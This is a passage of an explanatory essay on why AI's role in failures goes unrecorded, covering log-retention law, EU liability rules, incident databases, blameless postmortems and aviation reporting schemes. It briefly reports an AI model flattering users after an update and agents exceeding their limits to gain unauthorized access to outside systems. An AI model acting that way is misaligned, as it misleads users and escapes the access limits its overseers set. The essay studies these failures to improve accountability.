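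The court publicly reprimanded the lawyer, removed him from the case and referred him to the state bar. It also suspended him for six months, which led to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Order to Show Cause* (2026), which required him to explain why he shouldn't be suspended there too. Two months earlier, another lawyer who had misused AI was apologetic and forthcoming, and the same court didn't suspend him, fine him or refer him to the bar. In that court, at least, concealing AI misuse has brought lawyers much harsher penalties than admitting it.

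The case is a poor guide to what happens to companies, though. The lawyer destroyed a specific record three days after a specific order, and a third party's emails proved it. If a company set its records to be deleted automatically after 30 days, years before anybody complained, there may be no comparable evidence to find.

### Why the rule can favour keeping fewer logs

Rule 37(e) applies only to information that existed and that a party should have kept. It doesn't require a company to record its agent's tool calls, or to keep them for longer than a day if no lawsuit is foreseeable. A company that keeps detailed logs has to hand over the relevant ones when someone sues, and it could have avoided this without breaking the rule by never making them.

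Suppose the grocer expects a $1 million lawsuit over its agent and thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent will have been at fault. With complete logs, the grocer loses if the agent was at fault and wins otherwise, so the expected cost is $600,000. Without logs, the plaintiff wins with probability p, and the expected cost is p × $1 million. The grocer therefore does better without logs if p is below 0.6, which it may well be, since the plaintiff has to prove her case and the logs might have been her best evidence. If p is 0.3, having no logs lowers the expected cost by $300,000. An adverse inference would push p close to 1, but the grocer can avoid that risk by setting a short deletion timer before anybody threatens to sue.

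Companies still have good reasons to keep logs. Engineers need them to find out why an agent failed, and a company whose AI was not at fault needs them to prove it. Tesla, for example, says it would have been glad to have its snapshot earlier. Jurors may also distrust a company that can't explain what its own system did. But privacy is a legitimate reason to delete chats quickly, and a judge may find it hard to tell whether a company cares about privacy or is using it as an excuse.

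A company can also break a separate record-keeping law without committing spoliation. The committee that wrote Rule 37(e) noted that such laws often serve other purposes, so breaking one doesn't by itself prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit.

### What EU law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and some that serve as safety components in products such as machinery. Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide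 otherwise.

In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, the starting date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

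If a six-month minimum applied to the caterer's case, the log would still exist when her lawyer wrote on day 45. The minimum wouldn't help someone who discovered the harm a year later. It also wouldn't normally apply to the grocer's agent or to a coding agent like Kiro, because neither is usually a high-risk system. Article 12 describes what the logs must be useful for, but it lists what they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A company might therefore record that its system produced a result without recording who approved it.

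### The EU's presumption that a product was defective

The new EU Product Liability Directive addresses the same problem differently, by putting companies at a disadvantage if they come to court without evidence. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while US courts are still debating whether to do so.

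A person seeking compensation must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The claimant must still show that the defect caused the harm, but the court will presume this too if the harm is typical of the defect.

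Suppose the Key Largo crash had happened in Spain, in a car sold in 2027. If the victims made a plausible claim and the carmaker failed to produce a snapshot that was on its servers, the court would presume the car was defective. The victims wouldn't have to prove that the carmaker had hidden anything, which the evidence in Florida didn't establish. In the grocer's calculation, a rule like this raises p without requiring proof of intent, so keeping logs becomes the better choice for more companies.

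The outcome is less clear if the carmaker really has deleted the snapshot, since it could argue that the evidence is no longer at its disposal. The claimant might then use another provision, which requires a court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. According to the directive's introduction, a product may also be presumed defective if it lacks legally required logging equipment. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a developer could therefore face the presumption for building a high-risk system without logs.

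The directive only covers claims by individuals for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The caterer couldn't claim for her lost wedding order, and Amazon's customers couldn't claim for an outage. A claimant must also already suspect the product. If the public explanation blames an employee and never mentions AI, an injured person may not know there is a log to ask for.

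## What missing attributions do to safety learning

Engineers, like injured customers, need to know when AI played a part in a failure, because they use their company's past incidents to decide which tools to trust and what to repair first. When reviewers leave AI out, they record its failures under another heading, which can make a risky tool look safer than working without it.

### How missing labels reverse a comparison

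Suppose the grocer's engineers make 10,000 similar changes to its software in a year, half of them with an AI assistant. The 5,000 AI-assisted changes lead to 100 failures and the other 5,000 lead to 50, so AI-assisted changes fail twice as often. But reviewers note the AI's involvement in only 40 of the 100 failures and file the other 60 with the 50 ordinary ones. The record then shows 40 failures with AI and 110 without, and anyone who consults it will think that AI-assisted changes fail about a third as often as the others.

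Let *a* be the number of failures among AI-assisted changes, *b* the number among the others, and *s* the share of AI-linked failures that reviewers label. If both groups contain the same number of changes, then

observed ratio = *sa* / (*b* + (1 − *s*)*a*).

Each missing label does damage twice, because it takes a failure away from the AI group and adds it to the other group. With the grocer's numbers:

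| Share labelled (*s*) | Failures recorded with AI | Failures recorded without AI | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 40 | 110 | 0.36 |

The comparison reverses once *s* falls below 0.75. In general, it reverses when *s* falls below (*a* + *b*)/2*a*, which is always more than one half. So if reviewers label fewer than half of the AI-linked failures, AI will look safer than manual work no matter how dangerous AI is. Nobody knows the share they label, but it could well be that low, since doctors report only a small fraction of harmful drug reactions.

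Reviewers could prevent this without deciding whether AI caused each failure. The comparison only requires them to record AI involvement every time.

The effect also depends on where the labels go missing. The grocer knows, perhaps from the tool's usage logs, that half its changes were AI-assisted, and the labels are missing only from its reviews. Suppose instead that engineers had noted their AI use on a random 40% of AI-assisted changes, before anyone knew which would fail. The record would show 40 failures in 2,000 AI-assisted changes (2%) and 110 in 8,000 others (about 1.4%). AI would still look worse, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2. The reversal is therefore most likely at companies that count AI use carefully but write vague postmortems. A company that sets targets for AI use, as Amazon reportedly did, could easily end up in that position.

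### AI-written flaws in open-source software

Public code offers a real example of missing labels. Researchers at Georgia Tech run the Vibe Security Radar, which looks for security flaws that came from AI-written code. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that nobody had tracked such flaws before, and that the researchers have scanned more than 43,000 published security advisories. By early 2026 they had confirmed 74 such flaws, about 0.17% of the advisories.

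Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, explains in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the 74 cases are a lower bound. The team found no sign of AI in the remaining advisories, but AI may still have written some of the faulty code, so the percentage can't be taken as a reassuringly low failure rate.

The radar depends on traces that AI tools leave in a project's history, which developers can remove. OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on AI-written code, has more than 300 advisories, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most of the traces. Zhao estimates the true total across open-source software at 400 to 700, five to ten times the confirmed number (Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*). His estimate is an informed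 guess, extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw.

Some AI coding tools leave far more traces of their work than others. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that the most widely adopted agent, Copilot, is nearly invisible in the history of changes. Claude Code usually adds a signature to the message that accompanies a change, but a researcher who searched only for dedicated bot accounts could undercount its work by a factor of up to 30. A ranking of these tools by confirmed flaws would therefore partly reflect how easy their work is to recognize.

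### Repairs aimed at the wrong cause

Misfiled failures can also lead a company to choose the wrong fix. Suppose the grocer can afford either general training for its engineers, which would prevent a fifth of ordinary failures, or an automated check on AI-written code, which would prevent a fifth of AI-linked ones. Based on the record, the grocer expects the training to prevent 22 failures and the check only 8, so it pays for the training. In reality, the training prevents 10 failures, and the check would have prevented 20.

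A year later, managers find that recorded ordinary failures have dropped from 110 to 100, when they had expected 88. They may conclude that their engineers are careless, and order more training.

Training is sometimes the right answer. A course on reviewing AI-written code might prevent many of the AI-linked failures, but a manager is unlikely to commission one if the postmortems don't mention AI.

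The AI's developer also loses information, because a deployer that blames its own staff has no reason to tell the developer about the failure. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, so developers may not hear about those either.

Developers monitor their own systems, but this only partly makes up for customers who don't report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A harmful output can be even harder to detect remotely than a fault in the service. When the grocer's AI left the nut warning off a cake, the developer's monitoring would have shown an ordinary description of a cake.

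### Faults that many companies share

Companies that have never dealt with each other can have the same AI fault because they often use the same models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined 1,000 leading code repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which it attributes to shared AI models rather than shared programmers.

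One company that meets such a fault may reasonably blame its own settings. It takes several reports to make people suspect the model. Suppose ten organizations meet the same fault, each discloses it with probability 0.1, and outsiders recognize the pattern once three reports name it. If the organizations decide independently, the chance of at least three reports is

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) ≈ 0.07,

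or about 7%. If each discloses with probability 0.5, the chance is about 95%. At a disclosure rate of 0.1, about 60 organizations would have to meet the fault before the chance of three reports was that high.

The independence assumption is probably wrong. Companies may take advice from the same law firms and insurers, and one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own records, as happened among AI developers in 2026. In the extreme case, where all ten organizations make the same choice, the chance of seeing the pattern is the chance that they all disclose, which is 10% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one. More disclosure still helps, but much less than it would if the choices were independent.

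The reports also have to describe the fault in terms that let readers match one report to another. If one company reports a "misconfigured role", another "user error" and a third "a faulty software change", readers may not see anything in common among the three.

### What the incident databases lack

Public incident databases could collect such reports, but they contain few explanations from the companies involved. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build a shared body of incident data, but wrote in June 2026 that after eight years they had not done so.

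*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, hoping these would explain what had gone wrong. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a tagged response, and most of those responses weren't what the editors wanted. Many were reactions from victims or legislators. Others were company comments to journalists or regulators, which often blamed the user or another firm. For example, when a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it.

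Richards and colleagues found just five official responses that a company had volunteered, and none included what the company had learned or would do differently. They contrast this with the detailed investigations that regulators published after a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian. Macrae used those investigations in a 2022 study to identify 24 sources of risk, including some in the organization and its culture.

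Reports on failures of AI agents need even more detail, because an agent may take many steps before anything goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the agents' activity logs and details of their systems and the tools they used. Without these, researchers can sort incidents into broad types but cannot work out their causes. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain, and their list adds the agent's memory and degree of autonomy. They warn that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually may go unnoticed for more than six months, the period for which EU law will require companies to keep some logs.

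Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive check of what companies themselves disclose, in *Whose Risks Count?*. They combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must describe risks that matter to investors. In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

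Companies disclosed least when they only deployed the AI system. They had mentioned the type of risk beforehand in 24% of those incidents, compared with 58% of incidents where they only provided the system. Amazon, which often does both, had a warning about that type of risk in force for 8 of its 150 incidents. This doesn't show that any company broke the law, because a failure can hurt people without mattering to investors in a company of Amazon's size. Disclosure has also improved. Among incidents involving errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses, the share whose risk type companies hadn't mentioned fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

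What gets into the databases depends heavily on what interests the press:

- **Place:** *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in one public archive, the AIAAIC Repository, came from the United States alone.
- **Speed:** *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone could report.
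- **Industry:** Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that the OECD monitor's entries about workers clustered in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage.

Even recorded incidents can be hard to find. Ledford had to pick out 57 labour-related incidents in the AI Incident Database by hand because the database had no label for them. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant.

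These biases make the failures most useful to engineers less likely to be reported. A chatbot's shocking reply can make the news within hours, but a coding assistant that slightly raises the rate of bugs at thousands of companies gives journalists little to write about.

### Counts without a measure of use

Even a complete list of incidents can mislead without a count of how often people use AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* with conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which makes the problem look six times worse.

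Mengesha and colleagues then used surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI to estimate that the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

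Self-driving cars in California are an unusual case because both their crashes and their miles are recorded. Abraham and colleagues found that monthly counts in the AI Incident Database barely correlated with the collisions that companies had to report to the state (a correlation of 0.12). When they used each source to sort the months into stages, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", the stages matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles appeared to decline, though that decline could be due to chance.

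For other uses of AI, the companies that sell the tools, and some that use them, could supply an equivalent of miles driven.

### Why the most candid company looks worst

If some companies disclose a much larger share of their failures than others, additional reports can mislead people. Suppose two firms each make 5,000 AI-assisted changes. One has 20 failures and discloses 80% of them, so the public hears of 16. The other has 60 failures and discloses 10%, so the public hears of six. A customer who compares the public counts will choose the second firm, although it fails three times as often.

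The problem remains even if both firms disclose everything they know, because one may look harder for violations. Trout and colleagues note that companies that invest more in detecting violations find more of them. A company that expects customers or insurers to compare firms this way has another reason to stay silent.

A single company can mislead itself in the same way. If the grocer's reviewers start labelling 80% of AI-linked failures instead of 40%, the recorded number doubles from 40 to 80 even though nothing has become less safe. Managers might then restrict a tool that is no worse than it was the year before. If the reviewers label only 60%, AI-assisted changes still look safer than the others, and managers may trust this misleading comparison more because they know record-keeping has improved.

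This is a good reason not to rank companies by the number of incidents they disclose, or to compare one year with another after reporting habits have changed, but a much weaker reason to want fewer reports. An engineer who reads the first firm's 16 reports can look for the same faults in her own systems without knowing which firm is safer.

### What an incomplete record can still answer

One well-documented report is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. If the grocer published the history of its missing nut warning, other shops could test their own systems for the same fault the next day, even without knowing how common it was.

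Incomplete counts also set a minimum, as Zhao's 74 flaws do. They can show a trend too, if the share of incidents that people report stays the same. If the grocer's reviewers label 40% of AI-linked failures every year and the recorded number rises from 40 to 60, the true number has risen from about 100 to 150. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, so a flat count there could hide an increase in incidents.

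People who know an industry can get more from the same records than a statistical method can. Abraham and colleagues read the incident reports on self-driving cars without using the state's collision data. They used the companies and places named in the reports to work out when Waymo began driving in California and when its competitor Cruise arrived and left. These events explain much of the change in how many autonomous cars were on the road. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, so this was an easier test than diagnosing a new problem as it developed.

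An incomplete record can't show how often AI fails, which company is safest, or whether AI-assisted work is riskier than work done by hand. But a company can correct its own record with fairly little work. The grocer recorded 110 failures as ordinary, but 60 of them involved AI. If its reviewers recheck a random 22 of the 110, they should find AI in about 12. Applying that share to all 110 would raise the estimated total of AI-linked failures from 40 to about 100.

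With such a small sample, the estimate could be off by about 20 in either direction. But even 80 AI-linked failures would outnumber the 70 others, so the grocer would learn that its AI-assisted changes were probably the riskier ones. It could learn this only if it had kept the prompts and logs behind those 22 failures.

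## Reporting without punishment: blameless postmortems and aviation

The grocer's reviewers can link a failure to AI only if the people involved tell them about it, and an engineer who expects punishment has good reason to say little. Some software companies and aviation authorities have tried to learn more by promising not to punish people for what they report.

### Why punishment hides information

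John Allspaw, who then led technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made the best-known case for this approach in software in 2012. His essay, reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, describes a cycle that begins when an engineer contributes to a failure and the company shames, punishes or retrains her. Her colleagues then trust their managers less and stop giving details. As a result, managers know less about how people actually work, engineers hear less about hidden weaknesses, and errors become more likely.

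A blameless postmortem is meant to break this cycle by letting engineers say what they did, saw and assumed without fear of a reprimand. Allspaw argues that an engineer's action must have made sense to her at the time, or she wouldn't have taken it. If reviewers write down only what she should have done, they miss why it made sense, and the next engineer may do the same thing.

Allspaw drew on Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot who writes about "just culture", the attempt to balance learning from failure with accountability. In *Just culture* (2008), Dekker argues that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors but not from making them. In one of his examples, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff in Amsterdam in 1998 because the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. According to Moxon, an aviation journalist, a court found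 three air traffic controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them, and controllers' reports fell by half. This is a single case with no comparison group, but it suggests that a trial can discourage reporting even when nobody is punished.

In some organizations, the reporting system may be a bigger obstacle than fear. A host of The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, says this is probably the case in his recent experience, and that companies could achieve a lot by making the system easier to reach and understand. An engineer who has nowhere to record her AI use may leave it out even if she isn't afraid.

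Critics worry that a blameless system lets people escape responsibility. Dekker replies that accountability can mean deciding who should make changes for the future, as well as whom to punish for the past. Most organizations still punish sabotage or recklessness. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group, describes a "substitution test" for deciding whether someone deserves blame. The test is to ask a colleague with similar training whether he would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. If he probably wouldn't have, blame serves no purpose.

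Dekker thinks who applies such tests matters more than where the tests draw the line. He warns that a regulator may want to prosecute an individual to play down its own part in an accident. A manager who set a target for AI use would have a similar reason to blame the engineer who met it.

### Why "user error" can't be the last answer

Etsy (2016) gives an example, adapted from real notes, in the introduction to its guide for people who lead these reviews. After a nine-minute outage, an engineer apologized and said he hadn't been paying attention. His colleagues were ready to write "engineer error", but the facilitator asked him to recount the moments before he released the change. Two colleagues had approved it. He had then waited for the automated tests and checked the results page, which he remembered as showing zero failures.

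When he put the page on the big screen, a colleague pointed out that it showed 8, not 0. The small italic font had slashes through its zeros, so the two digits looked much alike. Most people in the room, including the facilitator, had misread it too.

Google asks its reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. It also rewards candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues applauded him and gave him two bonuses.

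Under these rules, a review should treat "user error" as a starting point. InfoQ likewise reports that reviewers at Etsy don't stop at "human error" when explaining a failure. Amazon went a step further than "user error" in explaining its December outage by citing misconfigured access controls, but it still classed the failure as a user's mistake.

A postmortem can spare people from blame and still find fault with their tools. Etsy's reviewers cleared the engineer by finding the fault in the results page. In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, Dekker recommends asking "what is responsible, not who", because people's actions depend on features of their tools and tasks. An AI assistant is one of those tools. The main argument for protecting engineers doesn't apply to an assistant, since criticizing it in a postmortem won't make its logs less complete.

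But it could make the people who built the assistant less forthcoming. Google's rule protects teams as well as individuals, so a reviewer at a company that makes its own AI might hesitate to name the model for fear of accusing the team that trained it. Etsy's example suggests a way around this. The head of the team that had redesigned the results page was in the room, and nobody accused him. He explained the confusing font himself and proposed changing it.

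### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

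An engineer who approves AI-written code can be in the same position. Suppose the grocer's coding assistant writes 60 changes a day and one engineer has six hours to review them, or six minutes for each. If she misses a bug, she did approve a faulty change, but no engineer could have checked all 60 carefully in that time.

A blameless postmortem protects a code reviewer from punishment, but it may still omit the AI's part in the failure, and could even make that omission more likely. A reviewer who might lose her job over the sentence "the reviewer missed the bug" has a strong reason to point out who or what wrote the code. Without that threat, she may accept the sentence without adding that an AI wrote it.

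### What an AI-aware review should record

The simplest remedy is to put AI on the form. Here is how the grocer might record the bug in its payment page:

| Field | The grocer's entry |
|---|---|
| AI use: did AI act, advise or produce anything? (yes, no or unknown) | Yes. A coding assistant wrote the change |
| Model and version | The assistant's name, the model behind it, its settings and the date of its last update |
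| Permissions | It could edit the payment code but couldn't release it |
| What the reviewer saw | 900 changed lines, a two-line summary written by the assistant, and a note that all tests had passed |
| What would have stopped the failure | A test for orders partly paid with a gift card, or a limit on the size of each change |

Reviewers should fill in the first field for every incident, even those that seem unrelated to AI. Otherwise they will tend to record AI use only when they already suspect it. They also need an "unknown" option, because without it an engineer who isn't sure what a supplier used would probably choose "no".

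The version matters because a developer can change a model without the deployer changing anything. The fourth field addresses the moral crumple zone. For example, "An engineer approved the change" sounds like carelessness until readers learn that she had six minutes to review 900 lines and had been given a reassuring summary. The last field can have several answers, and they need not concern the AI, so reviewers can recommend changes such as tighter permissions without implying that the AI played no part.

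A failure involving an agent needs a longer entry. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, data and other agents while they run, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing. They would have the entry describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the failure, including the versions of the agent's tools, the messages it exchanged and any tasks it passed to other agents. They also distinguish the autonomy an agent had from the autonomy it could have had. In the grocer's case, an engineer may have had the option to approve each deletion but turned the prompts off.

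More fields mean more work, and tired engineers may fill them in carelessly. Software can fill in the model, version and permissions if the company keeps the logs. Google has added structured fields to its postmortem template so that its engineers can analyze trends across incidents.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that a company can publish most of this information. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began reversing the update three days later. The postmortem names the model and the update, and suggests that training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened a safeguard against flattery.

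OpenAI also said its decision-makers had seen good results from automated evaluations and user trials, along with comments from some expert testers that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test before the release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI blamed no individual, but said its decision to go ahead was wrong and that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

Candour was easier here than in most cases because users were already posting screenshots of the flattery and OpenAI couldn't plausibly have blamed anything but the model. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of agents that exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Pustozerova and colleagues cite these incidents as a reason to describe agents systematically.

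### How pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Everyone aboard died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

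The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It concluded that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, and chose NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a description of a safety problem. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
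2. NASA screens the report. It sends accounts of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and accounts of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. In both cases it leaves the names in.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. An analyst may contact the reporter first if something is unclear.
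4. Analysts delete anything that could identify the reporter or other people involved. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and publish selected reports in a database and a newsletter.
5. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation in another way, it can still investigate, but the reporter can present the stamped strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

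The waiver in the last step applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation during the previous five years, and she has to file within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it. Even with the waiver, the finding of a violation stays on her record.

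The authorities can interpret these conditions strictly. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm article, describes a case in which the NTSB agreed that a pilot's conduct wasn't deliberate but held that it wasn't inadvertent either, so he lost the waiver.

People still use the system heavily. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though its newsletters list 8,846 for February 2026 and 9,881 for April. Airline and air taxi pilots sent about half of the reports in those two months.

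Some of these reports name an automated system. In NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), the first officer of an MD-11 describes an automatic landing in good conditions. At 20 to 30 feet the autopilot raised the nose as it should, then abruptly lowered it and disconnected. The aircraft hit the runway hard and bounced, and the crew climbed away and landed by hand. NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes, and a pilot has an interest in blaming the autopilot for a hard landing. But other MD-11 crews can at least watch for the fault.

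### What happened in Denmark

Denmark went further in August 2001 with a law that protected people who reported aviation incidents and also made reporting compulsory. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), fear of sanctions had previously kept controllers from reporting aircraft that came too close together. Under the law, a controller who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity and failing to report are both punishable.

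The law also gives people a reason to report before someone else does. Pilots and controllers must both file reports, so a pilot may well describe a controller's mistake. The controller is protected only if she has reported it too.

Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and, according to GAIN Working Group E, 980 in the first year after it. The regulator's figures support an increase of about this size. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) counts 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control, or roughly 870.

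This 65-fold rise greatly overstates how much more candid controllers became. All 15 earlier reports concerned aircraft that had come too close together. The first year under the new law brought 40 to 50 such reports, about three times as many. Most of the other reports covered matters that controllers hadn't previously reported, such as equipment failures and small departures from procedure. The protection and the threat of a fine were introduced together, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the threefold rise.

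EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines the same two elements. Aviation staff must report listed safety events to their organization within 72 hours, and the organization then normally has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the organization finds a safety risk, it must also send the authority its analysis. Employers may not penalize staff based on their reports, except for wilful misconduct or an extreme disregard of an obvious risk. Criminal law still applies, so reporters' protection depends partly on how prosecutors and courts judge their conduct. Dekker criticized this uncertainty in the regulation's predecessor.

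Legal protection hasn't ended underreporting. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, but 33% said they had left safety information out of their reports or not reported it at all. In an earlier survey in Australia, which had no comparable law, 57% of pilots trusted their airline's just culture and 53% admitted to underreporting. The law may explain some of this gap, but the pilots and their airlines could also differ in other ways.

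### How much of this could work for AI

The American bargain would be easiest to copy inside a single company, where the employer decides the punishment. Suppose the grocer bans unapproved chatbots but promises not to discipline anyone who discloses, within ten days of an incident, that they used one. The engineer who emptied the table of orders could explain where the command came from. The ban would still apply to anyone who stayed silent. Dekker recommends that a separate safety department, not the employee's manager, deal with incidents first. At the grocer, this department would receive the disclosures, as NASA does in the American system.

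But that would only help the grocer learn what its engineers know. The grocer could still keep AI out of its public explanation, just as the other airline in 1974 warned only its own pilots.

An outside body could collect reports directly from employees, who don't always share their company's reasons for leaving AI out. A company that sells a coding agent loses business by naming it as a cause of a failure, but an engineer who would otherwise be blamed may be glad to name it. The outside body could learn about AI's part in failures that companies describe as user error. It would also receive some reports that unfairly blame AI, and would struggle to identify them without the company's logs.

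The waiver would be much harder to reproduce. The FAA can persuade pilots to report by promising not to fine them or suspend their licences. Most software engineers don't need a licence, so they are more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Only their employer or a new law could remove those risks. The EU's aviation rules restrict what employers can do, so they are a closer model than the American waiver.

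Anonymizing reports would be harder too. A report about a common aircraft could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a detailed account of an unusual AI failure might point to one team. NASA's analysts could delete the grocer's and engineer's names, but they would have to keep the model and version for the report to be useful to others. If only one company uses that model in that way, readers will know which company it is.

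Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. Reporting AI failures would probably take several programs too, since a nurse, a programmer and a warehouse manager would notice different failures and describe them in different terms.

None of this gives the company itself a reason to report. NASA says its reports come "from individuals and not business entities", and the waiver protects a person who made a mistake, not an airline worried about its sales. Lawmakers could offer firms their own safe harbour, or follow the EU's aviation rules and require organizations to report while protecting their staff.

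Aviation also doesn't rely on voluntary reports alone. NASA passes reports of accidents on to the NTSB, whose investigators can demand evidence and publish their findings even if the airline objects. AI has no general equivalent. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature, and think that a single reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the fear of penalties discourages the reports that people would learn from. If lawmakers created only a confidential system for AI, the most serious failures might never get an independent investigation. Dekker also warns that protecting reports can keep information from people with a good claim to it, such as injured patients and their families.

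Aviation investigators can also check what people tell them. Large airliners carry flight recorders, and Danish investigators compare controllers' reports with radar and voice recordings. The nearest equivalent for AI is the log of an agent's prompts and commands, which a company may delete after 30 days.

Recorders work best if people don't expect the recordings to be used against them. After a 1995 crash in New Zealand killed four people, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording and charged the pilots with manslaughter. Dekker reports that other pilots then began disabling the recorders on their own flights, until lawmakers restricted how the recordings could be used. A company that fears its AI logs might be used against it in court could similarly turn off logging, and for most AI systems no law would prevent this.

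## Mandatory reporting in other industries: cars, devices and drugs

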